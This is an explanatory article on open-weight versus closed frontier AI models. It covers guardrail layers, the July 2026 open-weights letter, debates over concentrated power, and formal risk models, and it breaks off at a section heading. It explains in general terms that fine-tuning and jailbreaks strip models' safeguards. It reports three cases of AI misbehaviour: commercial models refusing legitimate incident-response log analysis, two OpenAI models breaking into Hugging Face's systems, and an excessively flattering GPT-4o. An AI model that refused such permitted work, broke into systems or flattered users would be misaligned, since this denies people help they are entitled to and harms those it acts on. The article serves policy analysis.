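# Open, decentralised frontier AI or closed labs' guardrails: the arguments and the evidence

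## What is open, what is closed, and what counts as a guardrail

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and other people can use it only through an app or an API (a programming interface that lets their own software send it requests). Developers and researchers disagree about which arrangement is safer, most sharply for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains that this is because the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make these models valuable seem to be largely the ones that a weapon-builder or a hacker would want.

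Defenders of open release say it keeps a powerful technology from being concentrated in a few companies, while critics say many safety measures, or guardrails, stop working once anyone can own a copy of the model. Judging between them requires knowing what a developer releases with the weights and what it withholds.

### Weights

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, divides a model into its architecture, its parameters and the code that runs it. The architecture is the layout of the calculation, and the parameters, nearly all of them weights, are numbers that set how strongly each step influences the next. The weights start out random. During training, the model predicts the next word in a text, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of words, the weights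 hold what the model has learned about language, chemistry or code. Later rounds of training turn this predictor into an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, and anyone who has the weights can do it.

The end product is a file. Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they would take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model is harder than storing it. Large 4, a model a third of that size from the French company Mistral, runs in compressed form on four of Nvidia's data-centre chips, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Most laptops can't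 run the largest models, so "anyone may run it" means anyone who owns or can rent that kind of hardware, including many firms, universities and well-funded criminal groups.

### From closed access to open source

Claude Fable 5.2, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, is a closed model. It runs on servers that Anthropic controls, and customers send requests and receive only the answers. On 3 December it had the highest score of any publicly available model compared in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026).

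Moonshot first offered its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the full weights by 4 November. It then put them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). By Raschka's measure, the model was then about two months behind the closed frontier. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on hardware Moonshot doesn't know about and retrain it for purposes Moonshot would reject.

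An open-source model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. The latest one listed in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released in November 2025. Outside researchers can search the data for the texts behind a particular behaviour, or change the training recipe and retrain the model from the start, which they could not do with the weights alone.

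People often use "open source" more loosely, for any downloadable model. The Open Source Initiative's definition for AI is strict about code and parameters, but a developer who cannot share some of the data may instead describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Even so, few prominent developers meet the standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the required account of the data. Some developers, such as Nvidia with its Nemotron models, publish much of their data but not all of it.

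Published weights also carry a licence. Lambert sorts these licences into permissive ones, such as those on DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, and custom ones that add conditions. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million. Other licences forbid listed uses, which makes them a nominal guardrail. Courts have yet to test many of these terms, and a licence does little to deter a user who already intends to break the law.

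For the risk of misuse, the important boundary is between closed and open-weight models. Zhang places it at the point where the weights become publicly available and, following earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists the resulting changes: access widens, customisation becomes easier, people can run the model locally, and the developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor its use. Someone who wants to strip out the model's guardrails needs only the weights, so publishing the data and code as well mainly helps people who want to study or rebuild it.

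### Publishing a model and training one together

Arguments for "open and decentralised" AI often conflate what happens to a model after training (open release) with how it is trained (decentralised training). Frontier developers normally train on many thousands of chips packed closely together, because the chips need very fast links to keep exchanging corrections to the model's weights. In decentralised training, computers in many places, often with different owners, exchange these corrections over ordinary internet connections.

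A model can be open without being decentralised, or the reverse. Moonshot developed Kimi K3.1 Pro as a single company and then gave the weights away. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and code. Many institutions backed that model and it is fully open, but it was trained on conventional central machines. Conversely, a network of owners could train a model jointly and then sell access to it through an API, as a closed lab does. If their software gave each participant only a slice of the weights, no participant could run the model alone.

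Publishing a model's weights lets other people use and alter it, but a company has to pay to train it first, so the supply lasts only as long as companies with large data centres choose to publish. Decentralised training, if it works near the frontier, would let people without such a data centre train a model of their own, and a government that wanted to stop them would have no single building to inspect. A successful open release is therefore weak evidence that decentralised training can reach the frontier, and a model trained that way may still be unsafe to publish.

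### The layers of guardrail

A guardrail is any measure meant to stop a model from doing or enabling harm. Developers use several together because each one sometimes fails. Zhang uses the common analogy of slices of Swiss cheese, in which a threat that gets through a hole in one slice will probably be stopped by the next.

Some guardrails are part of the model's weights. A developer can leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it well. More commonly, the developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests by showing it many examples in which a refusal is the correct reply. Refusal training changes the model's response but largely leaves the hazardous knowledge in place, so a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the refusal, can work on both open and closed models.

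Other guardrails are software placed around the model. Small programs called classifiers check requests and answers and flag suspicious ones. When a classifier fires, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes another response, in which a less capable model answers in Fable 5's place on some topics. Anthropic set the filter that triggers this switch cautiously, knowing it would catch some harmless requests, though it fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

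A developer that runs the model itself can also watch accounts over time. If a customer asks two hundred questions about software flaws in a week, the developer may investigate and ban them, even though a single such question may mean nothing. The developer can also check identities and give different customers different versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards around hacking and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work must apply through a verification programme. Developers can also stage access, giving a model to a small group of users first and to the wider public later.

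Publication affects these layers very differently.

| Guardrail | Where it operates | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous material left out of training | In the weights | Goes with every copy, though further training can supply what is missing |
| Trained refusals | In the weights | Go with every copy, though fine-tuning can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | In software around the model | Remain only where the person running the model keeps them on |
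| Account monitoring and bans | On the developer's servers | Cover only people who still use the developer's own service |
| Vetted or staged access | In the developer's control over who gets the model | Ends for the published version |

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say that outside filters are trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model. They are hardly more confident about trained refusals. They say enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them laborious. They count thousands of open-weight text models that people have publicly fine-tuned specifically to switch the safeguards off.

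Leaving material out of training looks more promising, since there is less for an attacker to uncover. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin reported that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, against 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts. The cuts evidently reduced the model's hacking ability, but the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the public still received a far more capable hacking tool. Hacking may be an especially hard case, because the knowledge needed to attack a system overlaps so heavily with the knowledge needed to defend it. Casper and colleagues list such overlap among the unsolved problems of data filtering.

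An open-weight developer can use the server-side layers before it publishes the weights, and on its own service afterwards. Moonshot had twelve days between opening its API and its deadline for the weights, and Mistral previewed Large 4 for three weeks. Casper and colleagues favour staged release because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before it releases the weights. Many customers will stay with the hosted version because a trillion-parameter model needs so much hardware, but the people the filters are meant to block have the best reason to stop using it.

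A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to correct a mistake in every copy. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies would still work.

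Closed developers use this ability both to tighten and to loosen guardrails. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 led to US export controls, Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). A month later, the company loosened a different filter, which cut the number of cases in which a biology question sent the user to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Users got both changes without downloading anything. Both changes also repaired guardrails that had not worked as intended, the first because it was too weak and the second because it was too strict, and Anthropic, as the model's owner, made the decision each time. Critics of closed labs object to that concentration of control as much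 as to the failures.

### The parties

Four Chinese companies are among the leading publishers of open weights: Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) with GLM, Moonshot with Kimi, Alibaba with Qwen, and DeepSeek. The Western open developers are more varied. Mistral is a company that builds models of comparable size. Ai2 and EleutherAI are research non-profits that publish data and code along with the weights. Hugging Face trains small models as well as running its website. Nous Research and Prime Intellect are start-ups that have trained models across the internet, so they have a stake in both decentralised training and open release.

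The closed labs, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep their most capable models on servers they control. But "open" and "closed" describe releases better than companies. Alongside their closed models, Meta has published Llama and Muse Spark Open, OpenAI has published gpt-oss, and Google has published the Gemma series. Amazon released Ergo, the highest-scoring American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, on 1 December 2026.

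A company can therefore favour openness for a small model and oppose it for a large one without contradicting itself, and few people on either side object to publishing a model that is years behind. The dispute is about which arrangement for models near the frontier would leave the world safer and power better distributed. These two goals may conflict, since an arrangement that prevents more attacks could also leave fewer people in charge.

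## The case for open development and the objections, as their authors state them

Supporters of open development think these two goals conflict less than that suggests. A world in which a few companies control the strongest models is, in their view, already unsafe, however careful those companies are. They have made the argument piecemeal, in an industry letter, company position texts and interviews. Joined together, it runs as follows:

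1. No actor can halt the race to build ever stronger AI.
2. It is dangerous in itself for only a few people to hold a powerful capability.
3. Guardrails that a few companies control are brittle. Attackers can breach them, the models behind them can leak, and a company can set them wrongly for everyone at once.
4. Many independent examiners find and fix more faults than a developer working alone.
5. Open development is therefore preferable to closed development.

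The start-up Nous Research comes closest to asserting all five claims. The most widely signed statement of the case for open development leaves out the one about the race.

### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The 25 signatories on the first day included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid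 Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The later list includes Nous Research, Prime Intellect, Hugging Face and Mistral, but not Anthropic or the four leading Chinese publishers of open weights.

The signatories argue that closed models can "be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They say that concentrating advanced AI in a handful of such models makes this worse by creating "a small number of single points of failure" and leaving critical technology with a few providers. They also say that open weights let many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards for it. They support these claims mainly by analogy with open-source software, which now underlies most of the internet.

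They warn that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", but they never claim that the race is unstoppable. They also concede their critics' main point, that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that prohibition is the wrong response to this risk, and that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

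That is a much weaker claim than saying open development is preferable, which helps explain how OpenAI could sign. Shortly before the letter appeared, Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The number of signatories is therefore poor evidence of how many would publish a frontier model. Many of them also stand to profit from open models.

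Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He rejected their claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In both cases he thought the opposite "at least as likely". He wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

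### An unstoppable race

Jeffrey Quesnelle, who runs Nous Research, "thinks there's no stopping" the AI race, according to Real Vision, which interviewed him for a podcast. The computer scientist and entrepreneur Andy Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that "the frontier will advance" and treats this as a premise that needs no defence.

Other advocates make narrower claims that are easy to confuse with this one. Nous Research argues in *Open Source AI Ethics*, a position text from before the 2024 American election, that secrecy fails because information "always finds a way out". It cites a hack of OpenAI's internal messages, a data leak at Anthropic and the leak of a Mistral model. Only the Mistral leak gave outsiders a model. The examples show that outsiders can get into AI companies' systems, but not that every model will leak. Even if every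 model did leak, a government might still be able to stop companies from training the next one.

Vincent Weisser, a founder of Prime Intellect, called trying to regulate compute, the computing power that AI needs, "extremely naive" and dangerous in a February 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Distributed Training, Decentralized AI*. He said that chips are too widely spread to control, in data centres on several continents and in people's homes, and that strict rules push them towards countries that are harder to observe. He gave the example of Bitcoin miners, who moved to the United States and elsewhere when China banned them. The comparison holds only if frontier training can move as easily as mining did, which depends on how well training works across scattered machines.

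Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, took the same possibility seriously. Much AI policy assumes that only a few organisations can gather enough compute to train a powerful model. He wrote that loose federations of organisations might join those few if models trained over the internet proved good and earned money. That would make the race harder to police, though he did not say that policing it would become impossible.

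Krikorian (2026) is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, he writes that the labs publishing frontier-class weights are mostly outside the US government's reach and that about two million open models are already on Hugging Face, so "there's no single kill switch to throw". He is right that no American rule could recall those models. But most of them are far from the frontier, and a government that can't withdraw old models may still be able to influence who trains the next generation.

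Many people inside the closed labs think the race can be slowed. On 28 July, four days after the open-weights letter, some of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Earlier that month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had proposed a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. The slowdown is meant to spread the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, over perhaps a decade instead of one year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

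The obstacles to any such agreement are large. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to the AI story, and that labs and policymakers feared slowing alone would give China the lead in frontier AI. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer a slower pace. This is good reason to believe that no single lab or country can halt the race by stopping, but it leaves open whether several could stop together if each could check that the others had.

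Amodei thinks the United States could hold China back with export controls and a crackdown on chip smuggling, because he believes China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He had made a similar argument in an earlier essay, which a forum writer disputed in February 2026 in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*. The writer pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a model comparable to leading American ones with a fraction of the usual chips, and suggested that the controls may have spurred Chinese innovation. DeepSeek's success shows that a lab can stay close behind despite a chip shortage, but Amodei's claim was that China could not overtake the United States.

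### Power in a few hands

All sides accept some version of the claim that concentrated power is dangerous. Prime Intellect (2024) said at its launch that the power to shape AI "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told TIME in 2023 that such concentration was "the biggest risk". Nous Research makes the point that controls outlast the people trusted to hold them by asking readers on the left how they would feel if Donald Trump controlled powerful AI, and readers on the right how they would feel if Kamala Harris did.

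Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. The policy itself troubled him less than the fact that the company "assumed the decision was theirs to make". Ben Brooks describes an economic version of the same danger in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). If open models always stay behind the frontier, he argues, businesses and public agencies will have to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies", an arrangement he calls digital feudalism.

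Amodei shares the fear of concentrated power but draws a different lesson. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States and use them for permanent military superiority or severe repression at home. He writes that it is irrelevant whether that government's companies publish their weights, because its most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret and gives only to its army and security service. Someone who fears concentrated power can therefore support controls on chips instead of open release. The forum writer adds that authoritarian governments already use open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance, so publishing weights can strengthen the governments that advocates of openness fear. The same writer still regards open models as one of the few existing checks on power.

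Several advocates of openness doubt that published weights are enough to spread power. In AI Engineer's *Vincent Weisser*, Weisser argues that access to weights means little while a handful of companies control the infrastructure for improving models. Krikorian thinks power is moving to the software around the model, which determines what an AI assistant can see, remember and do, and that closed labs are bringing this software under their own control. Brooks admits that if progress keeps depending on scale, only a few rich companies will be able to build frontier models, and they may share them only for a time. Scott (2026), writing from further outside the industry in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, criticises both camps' letters for pointing towards the same corporate future.

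If power lies mostly in data centres, customer relationships and surrounding software, a company could publish its weights and keep most of its power. Decentralised training would reduce dependence on large data centres, which is why Prime Intellect treats it as central. Konwinski prefers a research commons, in which universities, companies and public funders would pool enough compute to work at the frontier. He concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the budgets of the largest labs.

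### Brittle guardrails

Nous Research calls the idea that secrecy makes AI safe "security theatre", because any employee or supplier could leak secrets. According to TWiT's summary in *Building Ethical, User-Aligned AI*, Quesnelle also believes that users should choose a model's values and personality, because a company that hard-codes them can impose its own opinions on everyone.

Delangue has a recent example of a guardrail that was too strict. After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, its staff asked commercial American models to help analyse the logs. The models refused because the logs contained live attack code and the guardrails couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff instead ran a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. The case is good evidence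 that a central filter can fail people it should protect, but weaker evidence for publishing frontier weights, because a closed lab could also have helped by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version. However, Hugging Face would have needed that approval before the emergency and would have had to send its attack data to another company.

The forum writer argues against open models because Amodei's defences against misuse rely on refusals, classifiers and control over access, and a user who holds the weights can get around all three. If brittle guardrails are a reason to distrust closed models, this is a stronger reason to distrust open ones.

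Brooks accepts that closed access and filters "measurably lower risk across several categories", but argues that society can put defences elsewhere. Banks can block transactions, software companies can repair flaws, and suppliers of synthetic DNA or fertiliser can control what they sell. These measures work against open and closed models alike and do not depend on any AI company's good behaviour. How far they can replace closed access and filters depends on the threat, because a bomb-maker needs materials from a supplier, whereas a hacker may need only a computer.

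Krikorian doubts that closed labs' control is worth much. A lab can revoke access only for its own customers, he writes, and the attackers whom Amodei fears "were never customers". This argument is strong only while equally capable open models are available, because when a closed model is well ahead, attackers have a reason to become customers, and the lab's monitoring and bans then matter.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, suggested to the forum writer that much stronger closed systems would spot and stop a terrorist group using an open one. The writer replied that this assumes something close to worldwide surveillance within a few years, which Amodei himself regards as a grave danger in the wrong hands. A world full of open models might therefore need a very powerful central body to monitor their use, a particular worry for anyone who favours openness because it disperses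 power.

### Many examiners

Konwinski argues for openness on the grounds that "Safety is error correction." He says medicine, aviation and engineering became safer because talented people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes in the open. Nous Research says the community behind Linux, an open-source operating system, fixes flaws more than 50% faster on average than closed-source competitors. Weisser believes that people who jailbreak open models also produce the fixes, and that the world would be safer if all frontier models were fully open.

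Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Weisser, was sympathetic but doubted that the comparison with software fully holds. A programmer can read source code and see what it does, but researchers have only begun to interpret weights, and nobody can yet inspect a model and certify that it won't do bad things. Access to the weights helps outsiders test a model, but they understand it much less than they would an ordinary program whose code they could read.

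Open models also differ from Linux in that some users don't want repairs. The owner of a Linux server wants a security patch because the flaw exposes the owner's own machine, but someone who has downloaded a model to misuse it doesn't want to install better refusals. Outsiders who discover a jailbreak can help honest operators and improve the next release, but the malicious user's copy stays unchanged. The analogy with Linux works much better for faults that users do want repaired, such as hidden bias or insecure code.

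Labenz also raised the difficulty that a released model can become more capable later. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek reported that further training had dramatically improved the reasoning of mid-sized open models published by others. Labenz suspected that the original developers would not have predicted such a gain. Examiners might therefore judge a model harmless at release and be proved wrong a year later, when nobody can withdraw it.

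The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, so that they can find and fix weaknesses first. Amodei offers biology as a counterexample, writing that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Whether attackers or defenders gain more can therefore depend partly on whether the field is hacking or biology. Nous Research plays down the biological risk, arguing that the dangerous information is already in books and that having instructions doesn't make anyone an expert. The forum writer answers that leading models had already outperformed virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures, the practical skill that books don't supply.

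Prime Intellect, Weisser's company, worked with biosecurity researchers on METAGENE-1, an open model designed to detect signs of new pandemics in wastewater. Labenz describes it as incapable by design of generating new pathogens. Open developers can choose to build models that help defenders, as in this case, but a general-purpose frontier model lacks that built-in limit.

### Whether the conclusion follows

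Even if nobody can halt the race, each developer must still decide whether to publish its own models. Accepting the race as a fact can also lead to a case against openness. Krikorian describes an American government that sees itself in a contest with China and concludes that it should keep control of its best technology.

An advocate who argues for open release because the AI race is unstoppable also needs a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, older open models and other tools already create. Publishing adds little danger if attackers would get an equally capable model within weeks anyway, but if they would otherwise wait a year, defenders lose a year in which they could have repaired software or prepared vaccines. A short wait also weakens part of the case for publishing, because another open developer would soon have given the public a similar model.

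The case for openness also doesn't depend on the race being unstoppable. In September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, or deliberately slowing frontier development so that testing and safety work can keep up. The same day, in *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026), an AI infrastructure engineer, urged him to support a law that would make companies publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Gold presents this as a way to slow the race. Presumably a company that had to give each model away would have less reason to spend billions on the next. But his proposal exempts internal models, so a company might respond by keeping its strongest systems to itself.

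danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, wants governments to stop frontier development altogether. In his view that "does not require banning open weight models", because current ones are too weak, and their users too short of compute, to start the runaway self-improvement that he fears. So people can favour open weights because they think the race is unstoppable, because they hope to slow it, or because they think open models aren't what needs stopping.

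The letter's warning that closed models are "not inherently safe" is true, but it doesn't show that open models are safer. Evidence of breaches, jailbreaks and hidden failures shows that keeping a model closed carries some risk. To show that openness is safer, the signatories would need evidence that publishing the same model carries less. Many of the failures they cite would also add to the risk of publishing it, since a user who can jailbreak a closed model can usually do at least as much to an open one.

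Leaks are a partial exception. Stealing a closed model gives it to the thief but not to most defenders, whereas an open release gives it to both. Publication might well be safer if theft were certain, but if the lab could probably protect the model, publishing it would replace a possible leak to a few people with a certain release to everyone. The argument therefore depends on how likely theft is, who the thieves would be and what they would do with the weights, and a list of past security breaches provides only some of that information.

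A model doesn't always have to be published to benefit from many examiners. A closed lab could give outside researchers deep access to a model on its own servers, and Labenz wanted labs to do more of this while keeping some way to reverse a mistake. Researchers would still need the lab's permission, which Konwinski and Nous Research regard as the main problem. Because their objection is about power, it would stand even if permitted researchers found as many faults as they would in a published model.

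The claims about power, guardrails and examiners give reasons for openness, but they don't establish that those reasons outweigh the harm an irreversible release could do. Brooks tries to close this gap by putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. He argues that developers should be free to publish powerful models by default, and that governments should restrict them only on confident evidence of a risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. He wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". His rule may still hold if that evidence changes, but the conclusion he drew from it needs to be checked against the much stronger models of 2026.

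Amodei would have developers settle the matter by testing before release, and Brooks accepts that governments could require outside evaluations if necessary, so the two are closer than their rhetoric suggests. They may disagree about a model whose tests are inconclusive, which Brooks's default would let the developer publish. His critics can reply that an open release is irreversible, while a company that keeps a model closed can still open it later. He can answer that dependence on a few firms may also be hard to undo once a whole economy runs on their systems. But a default needs some way to handle exceptions. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi argues that no bill can deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government decides.

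Most of the argument can be tested against evidence. Whether anyone could halt or slow the race depends on how many chips frontier training needs, how well inspectors could track them and how far developers can spread training across the internet. It also depends on future politics, which people can only forecast. Experiments and incident records can show how often guardrails fail and how much difference removing them makes. Researchers can count the faults that outsiders find in open models, provided they also count how many repairs reach the copies in use. Market data can help to show whether open weights spread power, but no data can settle how much concentrated power is worth accepting to prevent an attack. Two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about openness because one is more afraid of an engineered pandemic and the other of a lasting monopoly.

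## What formal models say about spreading a dangerous capability

Formal models can show which quantities the risk of an engineered pandemic or a lasting monopoly depends on, and how much the risk changes with each quantity, though they can't establish how likely either outcome is. The models below cover how danger grows with the number of people who hold a capability, who ends up deciding to release it, how rivalry reduces caution, and whether a stronger tool helps attackers or defenders more. They are simple enough to work through by hand, and several predate today's open-weight AI models.

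### Many holders

Suppose N people hold a capability that could cause a catastrophe, and each has the same small chance p of misusing it in a given year, whatever the others do. Any one of them refrains with probability 1 − p, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one misuses it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each holder has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is about 10% with 100,000 holders and about 63% with a million. At first the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of holders. It then levels off because a probability can't exceed 100%, but the expected number of attacks keeps rising, reaching ten a year with ten million holders. Nobody can take back published weights, so the risk also accumulates over time. 100,000 people who keep a copy for ten years create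 the same 63% risk as a million who keep one for a year.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument without a formal model in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He imagines that engineering a destructive microorganism becomes cheap while protection against it stays prohibitively expensive. If there are many independent actors, he expects one of them to release it eventually, by accident, in a war, as part of a blackmail attempt or out of a wish to end the world.

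The result depends heavily on who counts as a holder. The 3 million monthly downloads that Casper and colleagues reported for gpt-oss-120b are a poor estimate of N, because one person can download a model many times, and most people who have it couldn't build a weapon with it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) sort holders by ability in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai. Their categories run from ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools, through skilled developers and professional teams to actors with resources like those of an AI developer.

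When people differ in this way, the risk depends on the sum of their individual chances. That sum is the same whether a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance, or a hundred people each have a 1% chance and the other 999,900 would never try. Vetting customers would achieve very little in the first case, because the risk is spread evenly. In the second, a closed developer that managed to exclude the right hundred customers would remove nearly all the risk and still serve almost everybody.

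The formula also assumes that people act independently, which they don't. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, so that ordinary users can run the unsafe version without any skill. One team's decision therefore raises the chance that each less skilled user will misuse the model.

Uncertainty that all holders share has a different effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model is no use for causing a catastrophe and a 10% chance that it is useful, and that if it is, each of a million holders has a one-in-100,000 chance of misusing it in a year. The average chance per person is still one in a million and the expected number of attacks is still one, but the chance of at least one attack drops from 63% to about 10%. If the model does turn out to be dangerous, however, the expected number of attacks that year is about ten. This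 should reassure someone who fears any attack at all much more than someone who fears several at once.

Detection lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. If police, laboratory suppliers and others stop nine attempts in ten, the risk from a million holders falls from 63% to about 10%, enough to offset a tenfold increase in holders. A closed developer can help by sharing its own logs, whereas after an open release other people have to do the detecting. Defence reduces the damage an attack does. A vaccine may not deter an attacker, but it saves lives after the attack. Publishing a model increases the number of holders and probably the share of attempts that nobody notices, but it may reduce the damage if defenders use the model well.

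### The most optimistic developer decides

People can hold the weights only if some developer has published them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why that decision can go wrong even when every developer means well. Suppose several developers can each publish an equivalent model. Release has some true value for the world, positive or negative, but each developer sees only an estimate, equal to the true value plus a random error, and publishes if that estimate is above zero. One release is enough to make the capability public, so the developer with the highest estimate decides for everyone.

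In their worked example, the errors in developers' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value of the release is −1. A single developer would then wrongly judge the release to be good about 16% of the time. Using the same formula as before, with 0.16 in place of one in a million, the chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is about 29% for two developers, 50% for four and 82% for ten. No developer in the model is greedy or biased towards release. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but the release happens if even one developer judges it to be good.

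Unlike the developers in the formal model, real ones gain customers and reputation from a release, so their estimates are probably biased towards publishing. They also use many of the same safety tests, so they tend to make the same errors. That lowers the chance that one developer alone underestimates the danger and publishes, but raises the chance that they are all wrong together. The formal model also fits the first release of a capability much better than later ones, because releasing an equivalent AI model afterwards adds far less to what is already available.

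Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position defer to each other more. They could pool their information, hold a vote or obey an institution that decides for all of them. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 settled on guidelines. National laws don't fully solve the problem for AI, because the government most optimistic about a release is the most likely to permit it.

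Developers who can't communicate can still set a higher threshold for acting on their own estimates. When good and bad initiatives are equally common, the best policy in the model is to act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two developers, and above 1 if there are four. The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* criticises readers who treat the curse as a flaw in all agents rather than in those who take their own estimate at face value.

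Deferring to the majority can also prevent beneficial actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the others, and that a vote could include outsiders affected by the decision. Another forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues the opposite and observes that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Advocates of openness have a particular reason to care who votes, because a vote among only the leading labs would leave control with the companies whose power they want to dilute.

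The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an initiative. The most pessimistic member then decides, and too few good initiatives go ahead. Requiring every major government to approve an open release would cause this problem. So would a joint slowdown that needs every frontier developer to take part, because a single developer that sincerely thought the slowdown was a mistake could make it fail by carrying on.

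### Speed against safety

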